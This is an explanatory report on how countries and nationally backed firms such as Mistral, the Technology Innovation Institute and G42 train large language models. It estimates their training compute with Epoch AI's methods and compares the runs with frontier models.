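# Sovereign and national-champion AI model training outside the United States and China

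## What are sovereign models, and how is the size of a training run measured?

A sovereign AI model is one that a country has built, or adapted from an existing model, under national direction so that it can run and change the model without a foreign supplier. American and Chinese companies train most of the world's largest AI models, but in the past few years governments and nationally backed companies in France, Britain, the rest of Europe, the Gulf states, South Korea, Japan and India have trained large models of their own. Their announcements tend to feature parameter counts, chip counts or sums of money, any of which can make a modest project sound enormous. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, allows a fairer comparison. Most developers do not publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it.

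Most of these models are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token in a text. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A training run is the single continuous job that produces the parameters. The computer feeds the model trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers first pre-train the model on a large, general body of data, then post-train it to shape its skills and behaviour. They also run many experiments before the final training run, but by convention, training compute excludes these experiments.

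### State programmes and favoured companies

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, treats AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI systems. It concludes that almost no country can be independent in every layer, from minerals and energy through chips to data and models. A sovereign model gives a country control of one layer, the model itself. The country holds the weights, but the chips used to train them usually came from abroad.

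South Korea's planned model for cyber defence is a clear example of a state programme, because the government chose its purpose and set its deadline. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised the model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). The ministry plans to train the country's existing sovereign models further on security data.

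A national champion is a private company that a state favours with money, chips or contracts as its country's AI developer. Mistral AI, in Paris, is the best-known European case. It began in 2023 as a venture-backed start-up, and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, joined its first funding round. Mistral decides for itself what to train and whom to sell to. The two categories can overlap, since a champion may train a sovereign model under a government contract. But the difference affects how easily outsiders can measure a training run, because a ministry that pays for a model can insist on publishing the details, while a private company may prefer to keep them from its competitors.

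### Why states want their own models

Governments give several reasons, which Tanner and colleagues group under security, economic value, local language and norms, and influence over international rules. On language, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that only 8% of the tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 models were multilingual, and that 8% had to serve every language but English. A country whose language makes up a small part of that share has reason to worry about using such a model in its courts and schools. On security, few governments want to handle military data or run power grids and emergency services with a system that a foreign company or state can inspect or switch off. Until 2026 the risk of a switch-off was mostly hypothetical. On 12 June that year, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for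 every foreign national, inside the United States or out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company complied by disabling both models for all its customers, Americans included. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later but kept the right to reimpose them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In the same weeks OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch", and the South Korean cybersecurity plan followed within weeks. These events show that the fear of losing access has a basis, but not that a home-made model is good value. Tanner and colleagues also warn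 that "sovereign AI" can be a cover for protectionism and for public investment that nobody ends up using.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP consists of ten million billion billion operations. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of such operations a chip performs in a second.

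There are two main ways to reach a total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide of a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI models, sets out both. The first counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. If the developer goes through the same data more than once, the tokens are counted again each time. "Active" parameters are those used to process a given token. In an ordinary, or dense, model, all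 parameters are active.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the best model on which to try this, because Meta published nearly everything the sum requires. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵, but Meta very likely used the same formula, so the match probably doesn't confirm the estimate. An independent check has to use a different method.

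### Counting the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, which Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip for the 405B model. Meta used up to about 16,000 of these chips at once, so the hours amount to some 78 days of the whole cluster. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta reported its utilisation, according to Nvidia. So:

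30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That figure assumes the chips ran at full speed. At 35% utilisation, the total falls to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with the first method. But Meta measured utilisation of 38–43% at different stages of the run. Each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second in the main configuration, which gives a total of 4.4 × 10²⁵, about 17% above the first method's result.

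Most of that gap arises because the rule of six leaves out some of the work in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the same passage. Nvidia publishes a fuller count for this model of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per sequence, or 2.65 trillion per token at the 8,192-token length used in its worked example. The rule of six gives 2.43 trillion per token (6 × 405 billion). Using the larger number in the first formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁵, within about 7% of the hardware figure. The remainder probably reflects hours when Meta's chips were reserved for the job but doing no useful work. Faulty chips alone interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times.

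The two methods agree to within 20%, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close enough because the training runs being compared differ by a factor of ten or more.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. The guess introduces only limited error. If Meta had published only its chip-hours, assuming the usual 30–50% utilisation would have given a range of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which includes the correct figure.

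Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. In FP8, an 8-bit format that developers increasingly use to save time, an H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the BF16 figure, so an analyst who confuses the two will be off by a factor of two. Multiplying the number of chips a country has bought by the time since it bought them gives the capacity of a cluster, not the size of a training run. A single run rarely uses the whole cluster for the whole period, and the chips are also used for experiments and for serving users.

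### Why total parameters mislead

The word "active" in the first formula matters because many recent models are mixture-of-experts models. In these models, part of the network consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The other experts are idle for that token, so they add to the model's size and the memory needed to run it, but add almost nothing to the arithmetic of training. Epoch AI therefore counts only the active experts, as does *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that compares the compute used to train a range of open models.

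The compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters. Suppose a government announces such a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the number of tokens gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameters instead gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high, and newspapers could then report a national model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. This is the easiest mistake to make about a sovereign model, because the headline number of parameters is nearly always the total, and it always overstates the compute.

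Adapted models can lead to a similar error. Epoch AI includes in a model's training compute the compute of any pre-trained model that it incorporates, and records fine-tuning, the later training on top, in a separate column. This is a sensible way to describe a model, but it can badly overstate what a country has done. If a ministry downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it for another week on local newspapers, the resulting model has a training compute of at least 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly all of which Meta used. The national effort is only the additional training. For a model trained from scratch, meaning from random starting weights, all of the training compute counts as national effort.

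### How far to trust an estimate

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to each entry in its database. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The methods guide treats these as 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for roughly one entry in ten.

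An estimate is Confident if the developer reports parameters and tokens, or if utilisation is the only thing left to guess. A further ambiguity can lower it to Likely. For one medical model, the developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. Speculative estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for undisclosed values.

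The guide uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry. Taken literally, the label means that the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, against an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, but the evidence supports a narrower range. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second, so a utilisation of 30–50% gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the leak is right, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, so the label mostly reflects doubt about the leak.

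When a developer discloses neither the tokens nor the chips used in training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects the scores of other models with known training compute on many benchmarks and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the developer's model, and takes the median of these estimates.

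The institute tested this method by holding out models of known compute one at a time and estimating each as if its compute were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵, an error of about 1.5 times. The error was larger for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese mixture-of-experts model, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.6 times the true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

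The DeepSeek result is a reason for caution in applying the method to national models, because the method overestimates the compute of a developer that gets good scores out of little compute. Training techniques also improve every year, so curves drawn from older models tend to overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer. It is also circular to estimate a model's compute from its scores and then use that estimate to judge how well it scores for its compute, and Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how scores relate to compute.

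### The frontier

A run also needs something to stand beside. Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten largest in the world by training compute when it came out, so the bar keeps rising. These four runs mark its course:

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
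| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |

Only Meta published its own figure. The rest are Epoch AI estimates, with the one for Grok 4 taken from a later summary of its findings. Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the training time, the available hardware and xAI's public statements, and rated it as high-precision. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model in its database above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

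Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold according to Epoch AI. The table fits this rate, since Grok 3 came 23 months after GPT-4 and used 22 times as much compute. At that pace, a run that would have led the world in one year is a fifth of the leading size a year later. If a national programme aims to match the frontier at the time of its announcement and takes two years to finish its model, its training run will use 1/25 of the compute of the leading run at that point.

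In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, more than a year after its release. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, keeps the growth rate at fivefold and lists no larger run. Someone has probably trained a larger model since Grok 4, but the leading American companies have stopped disclosing how much compute they use, so the known record now depends as much on what companies disclose as on what they train.

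The size of 2026 training runs can only be inferred. A typical estimate is based on a leading company using 200,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, for a single three-month run in the FP8 format at 40% utilisation. The second formula then gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two and a half times the training compute of Grok 4. Every input is an assumption. No company has confirmed the number of chips or the duration, and the same chips running in BF16 would have performed about half as many operations.

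The figure could be too high or too low. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more, and that it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use around half its chips on one run for three months when it also needed them for customers and experiments. The companies have many more chips now, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. On the other hand, if training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 3, the frontier would be near 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, six times the inferred figure. But a trend line isn't evidence that any particular run took place, while the inferred figure is at least based on chips that exist.

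The known frontier is therefore about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the inferred frontier about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Anyone comparing a national run with the frontier has to specify which figure they are using. The American companies have probably trained larger models in private, in which case the known figure understates their lead. The inferred figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

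## How large are Mistral's training runs, and who pays for them?

Mistral has released four flagship models since the start of 2024, and each probably took around 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The money has come mostly from private investors, with some from public funds, and over the same period the company has moved from rented chips to its own. Mistral does not publish its training compute. The best figures for the two 2024 models are outside estimates, but the company has disclosed enough about its chips to allow a rough calculation for the two later ones.

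Mistral's founders already knew a good deal about training models efficiently. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind on Chinchilla, a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, they worked together on the paper that introduced the first Llama models.

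### Mistral Large and Large 2

Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Mistral Large 2, released later in 2024, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It labels both estimates "low-precision".

Epoch AI estimated the compute used for Mistral Large by dividing the training cost by the price that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charged for its chips. This gives the number of chip-hours Mistral could have bought, which the hardware formula converts into FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8.8 million H100-hours, which would cost about €18 million at an illustrative price of €2 an hour. A start-up with €490 million in the bank could easily pay that.

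This method has two weak points. A company that rents thousands of chips for months rarely pays the list price, and with a one-third discount the same money would buy 50% more chip-hours. The cost might also include experiments and failed attempts, in which case the final run was smaller than the estimate.

For Large 2, Epoch AI combined what it knew about Mistral Large with details of the training cluster and an estimate from benchmark scores. The result matches its estimate for GPT-4, so in mid-2024 Mistral was training at about the scale OpenAI had reached two years earlier. But any error in the Mistral Large estimate carries over to the one for Large 2. The benchmark method also tends to overestimate the compute used by efficient developers, and Mistral may well be one, so the true figure for Large 2 could easily be nearer 10²⁵.

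### Large 3

Mistral switched to a mixture-of-experts design for its next flagship, Large 3, released in December 2025. The model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Mistral (2025) said it had trained the model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips but did not say how long the run took.

An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed. At 35% utilisation, 3,000 H200s perform about 9 × 10²² operations a day. A two-month run would use 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would have needed nearly four months to reach 10²⁵.

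The token formula gives a similar range. With 41 billion active parameters, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 20 trillion would take 4.9 × 10²⁴, and 40 trillion would take 9.8 × 10²⁴. Mistral does not disclose the actual token count. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on disclosure, quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

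The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model released the same day as Large 3, Mistral ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Mistral probably trained Large 3, its flagship, on at least as much, so 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a reasonable minimum for that model.

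The form doesn't narrow the estimate much further, because its top category, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, covers both 11 trillion and 60 trillion. Large 3 has its own summary, which AIAL, a Dublin research group, gave a C for both transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

Mistral's legal documentation also classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model". This label is only weak evidence that the training run was below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, since models with systemic risk are also general-purpose models. The available evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate than about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a factor of two either way. Large 3 was therefore probably a smaller run than Large 2, even though Mistral finished it more than a year later.

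### Large 4

Large 4, which Mistral nicknamed "Le Chonk", is the company's largest model so far and the one outsiders know most about. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026. It said the model has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and that it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, rounded the number of GPUs to 4,000 and reported that training took roughly two months, which is the most important detail for estimating the size of the run.

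Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2,500 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times as many as an H100. At 35% utilisation:

3,800 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 2,500 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 = 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using 4,000 chips instead raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Varying utilisation over the usual 30–50% gives a range of 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁵.

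Two other uncertainties could each double the result. If Mistral trained in the 8-bit format, the chips' peak speed was twice as high. The chip count is also slightly ambiguous, because Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs in pairs attached to a Grace processor. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, takes the 3,800 to be pairs, or 7,600 GPUs. However, the plain reading is 3,800 individual GPUs, because Mistral wrote "GPUs".

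The token formula is a useful check on all this, even without a token count. Each token costs about 290 billion operations (6 × 49 billion), so a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies nearly 60 trillion tokens. That is almost four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It isn't impossible, since Large 4 also learned from images and Mistral may have gone through some of its data more than once, but it is a lot. This is how the total changes with fewer tokens, and what each total implies about how well Mistral used its chips:

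| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
| 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 24% |
| 60 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 36% |

The last column assumes 3,800 GPUs, 60 days and 16-bit peak speed. For an experienced team, 12% would be a poor result, but around 20% would be acceptable because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. The experts are on different chips, which must repeatedly send tokens to one another and sit idle while they do.

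The same check makes the doublings look unlikely, because a run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether through 8-bit arithmetic or twice as many GPUs, would have needed about 117 trillion tokens. So 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a fair working figure for Large 4, but the true figure is more likely to be lower than higher, and could be as low as 6 × 10²⁴.

### What came out with the weights

Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days later than Franzen had reported it would. The release replaced guesses about the model's design with facts, but the number of training tokens, the one input the first formula still lacks, remains unknown.

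Most reports give 49 billion active parameters, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the larger figure includes the layers that convert tokens into numbers at the start and back into tokens at the end. Using 52 billion would raise the token-based totals by 6%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

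Maier also reports that the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters in total and sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, plus one expert that handles every token. That would put roughly 1,030 billion parameters in the 128 experts. Each token uses one thirty-second of those, or about 32 billion, plus about 17 billion that are used for every token, which adds up to the 49 billion used per token.

Between the preview and the release, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters based on how well it does. This noticeably improved the model's coding but added almost no FLOP to the two-month run.

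Deutscher reports that Large 4 generated 33 billion tokens a day in these exercises, and that Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on one takes six, so a day of this work comes to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that rate, three weeks would total 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the main run. Generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle, so this kind of training can occupy many chips while performing few operations.

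If the reported two months included some reinforcement learning, the chips spent less of that time near 35% utilisation, which is another reason to suspect that 1.7 × 10²⁵ is too high.

### Little or no growth since 2024

Put side by side, the four estimates show no clear upward trend:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Training cost and chip prices |
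| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Cluster details and benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 chips, assuming two months |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 chips, reported two months |

Each of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the errors could be hiding real growth. If Epoch AI's figure for Large 2 is too high by a factor of 2.2, the benchmark method's average error, the corrected figure would be 9.5 × 10²⁴. If Mistral also achieved 50% utilisation on Large 4, the figure for that run would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Even then, Mistral's flagship run would have grown only 2.6-fold in a little over two years, while frontier runs, growing fivefold a year, would have grown about 35-fold.

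Mistral reached a trillion parameters without a larger training run by moving to mixture-of-experts designs. Its computing capacity grew too. The 3,800 Blackwell chips have about as much computing power as 9,600 H100s, roughly three times that of the cluster used to train Large 3. But Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so Mistral's largest known training cluster was still smaller than one Meta had two years earlier.

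### From rented chips to its own

Mistral first rented chips from Scaleway and the American company CoreWeave, which let it start training without building a data centre. It became dissatisfied with renting, saying that many providers did not understand how large-scale training uses chips or how much stability it needs. A single failure can halt a training run spread over thousands of chips. In June 2025, the company announced Mistral Compute, a plan to build its own data centres in partnership with Nvidia.

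It needed far more money for that than for renting. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists the company's equity rounds:

| Date | Amount raised | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | €105 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | €490 million |
| June 2024 | €600 million | €1.09 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €2.79 billion |
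| September 2026 | €3 billion | €5.79 billion |

Four-fifths of the money came in the last two funding rounds. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines used to print advanced chips, led the September 2025 round, which valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory chips and phones, led the next round, which valued Mistral at about €21 billion. Landauro and Howcroft reported for Reuters, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, that Mistral called the Samsung-led round the biggest equity round ever for a privately owned European technology company.

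Mistral also borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a site near Paris, according to *Mistral Large 3*, a report on the company by the software consultancy IntuitionLabs. That is about $60,000 a chip, which presumably includes the servers and networking around it. The same report mentions a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden.

The GB300 belongs to the Grace Blackwell family, so the 3,800 chips behind Large 4 may have come from this purchase, though Mistral's launch post gives their location only as Europe. If they did come from it, the company used just over a quarter of the new chips for its flagship.

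The €3 billion arrived in September 2026, a month before the preview of Large 4 and after most or all of its two-month training run, so it can have paid for very little of that model. Mistral must have paid for Large 4 mainly with the €2.8 billion of earlier equity and the loan, worth roughly €700 million. It had raised €490 million when it released its first Large model. Between the two models, its capital grew about sevenfold, while the training compute grew by perhaps a half.

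Chips also became cheaper per unit of computation over those years, which makes the gap more striking. A final training run evidently accounts for only a small part of Mistral's spending. The rest has to cover experiments, data centres, computing for customers and a staff that has grown quickly. Franzen reports that Lample, the chief scientist, has expanded the science team from three researchers to about 300.

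### What makes Mistral a national champion

As early as December 2023, Mensch described Mistral's mission as "to create a European champion", according to Contrary Research. Governments have since helped in several ways.

Public investors have bought shares in Mistral. Bpifrance, the French public bank, joined the first funding round and is still an investor. Luxembourg first invested in the Series D round of September 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). The most significant new public backer is the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led that round. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a European Commission vehicle of roughly €5 billion. The Swedish investment firm EQT manages it. The fund's investment made Mistral something of a European champion as well as a French one.

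They are also customers, although public evidence of contracts is limited. *Mistral AI Eyes €3B at €20B Valuation*, a blog post based on TechCrunch's reporting, mentions work with France's army and the government of Luxembourg. Before releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral let state authorities and selected security companies test a version with fewer restrictions and stronger capabilities for cyber operations. A government can run the released model itself. Stanciuc reports that a compressed version fits on four of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which even a small ministry could afford.

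The most visible part of Mistral's backing is political. President Macron praised Mistral Compute, according to IntuitionLabs, which cites *Le Monde*. In June 2026, the American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models strengthened the case Mistral had long been making to governments. The Samsung-led funding round closed less than three months later, and the order could have helped even if no investor had it in mind.

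Still, Mistral is a national champion only in a loose sense. The public money in these rounds bought shares and did not commission a model. Much of the private money is foreign, from investors including South Korea's Samsung and the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock and PSG Equity. The chips are American too. France and the European Union have secured a company that trains in Europe, under European law, and publishes weights that nobody can disable from abroad.

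### Is Mistral becoming a computing company?

A less flattering reading of Mistral's finances is that it is becoming a computing and services business that trains models on the side. It now owns or has ordered several times as many chips as it used for its largest known run. It sells computing capacity and model hosting as standalone products. In August 2026 alone, it announced regional computing services, new European infrastructure and a partnership with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. It also trains and adapts models for individual customers, using the same software it used for Large 4.

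Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use a model for any purpose, including selling access to it. For Large 4, Maier explains, any company that wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. The restriction makes sense for a company that earns money by hosting its own models, but it also means that a European cloud provider cannot compete with Mistral in serving the continent's leading open model without that licence.

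Mistral says research comes first and the rest of its work depends on it. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the €3 billion would go towards powering the company's models and investing in frontier research. Orrick's announcement also described that research as the foundation of Mistral's infrastructure and products. Lample told Franzen that Mistral was expanding its training capacity and that still larger models would follow Large 4.

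Mistral also has a practical argument for using the same cluster for training and for customers, as it did when it served the preview of Large 4 on the infrastructure that had trained it. A developer that spends two months a year training one flagship model needs another use for its chips in the other ten. Customers who pay for those months let it own a larger cluster than training alone would justify. OpenAI and Google also split their chips between training and customers, and people don't generally take this as a sign that they have given up on models.

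This defence has merit, but so far it relies on promises. By October 2026, Mistral's capital and stock of chips had grown much faster than its training runs. The company had had little time to scale up those runs, since it borrowed the money for the 13,800 chips only in March and raised the €3 billion only in September. A flagship model trained on most of the new cluster would be good evidence that the computing business is paying for research. Another run near 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 would suggest that the critical description is right.

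## How large are the runs behind Falcon and other Gulf models?

The Gulf states have far more money to spend on AI than Mistral does, but their documented training runs are no larger. The largest run with published details, for an Emirati model called K2-V2, used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate for Mistral Large 3. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, may have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the evidence for that is weak.

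The Emirati figures are more reliable than Mistral's because developers in the United Arab Emirates usually publish their models' parameter and training token counts. With those counts, the first formula gives training compute to within perhaps 20%.

### Falcon

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body (Al Bayan's *Technology Innovation Institute launches "Falcon Emirati"* (2026) describes the link). The institute began training in December 2022 and produced three models from scratch, as Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*. The largest, Falcon-180B, is a dense model with 180 billion parameters, which saw 3.5 trillion tokens:

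6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Almazrouei and colleagues give 43,500 petaflop/s-days, which is the same total, since a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. They probably used the same formula. The number of chips allows a rough check. The institute rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon's cloud, which would have needed 34 days at full speed, or 68 to 113 days at the usual 30–50% utilisation. That fits a run that started and finished within a year.

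Amazon's chips were cheap partly because the links between them were slow, at 50 gigabits a second per chip. Slow links keep chips waiting longer for data from one another, so the institute wrote its own training software to compensate.

Training Falcon-180B took a little under a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, which came out the same year. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. No other Gulf model, except possibly Aramco's, has come as close to the frontier in training compute.

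The institute's next model was much smaller:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A100 chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 384 | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 384 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | up to 4,096 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon2-11B | 11 billion | 5.5 trillion | up to 1,280 | 3.6 × 10²³ |

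Malartic, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) write in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* that they chose a smaller model so that people would find it easier to use and to build into other software. Falcon2-11B fits on a single Nvidia A10, a modest chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas Falcon-180B typically needs a server with eight A100s. It also beats Falcon-40B on their benchmarks and costs users less to run. The choice followed a wider change in the field, after researchers found that the first very large models were trained on too little data for their size and that small models keep improving when trained on far more tokens than had been usual.

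This is a good argument for a smaller model, but it doesn't by itself explain a smaller run, because a developer can spend the same compute on fewer parameters and more tokens. Falcon2-11B used 50% more compute than Falcon-40B, with about a quarter of the parameters. Matching Falcon-180B's compute, however, would have taken 57 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the institute used.

For the same reason, the later Falcon runs may not all have been small. The largest Falcon 3 model, from the end of 2024, had 10 billion parameters, but the largest in the Falcon-H1 family of 2025 had 34 billion. Training a model of that size on about 18 trillion tokens, which was not an unusual amount by then, would take as much compute as Falcon-180B. So the institute may well have matched the compute of its 2023 run, though it is unlikely to have far exceeded it.

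By contrast, the institute's October 2026 release, Falcon-Emirati, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in the Emirati dialect, according to Al-Ittihad's *"Technology Innovation" launches "Falcon Emirati"* (2026). Even if the institute had trained it from scratch on 22 trillion tokens, the run would have used only a quarter of Falcon-180B's compute. It probably used much less, because there isn't much written Emirati to train on.

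### Jais and the supply of Arabic text

Little Arabic dialect text exists, as work on the Jais models shows. Jais is a family of Arabic-English models that the Abu Dhabi company G42 builds with partners. The first appeared in August 2023, with the paper *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023). For its successor, the developers gathered about 600 million tokens of text in 17 varieties of Arabic, a tiny amount for a language model.

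*Jais 2* (2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. G42's subsidiary Inception, the American chipmaker Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi, trained both from scratch. They used about 2.2 trillion tokens, so the larger model took 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter as much as Falcon-180B.

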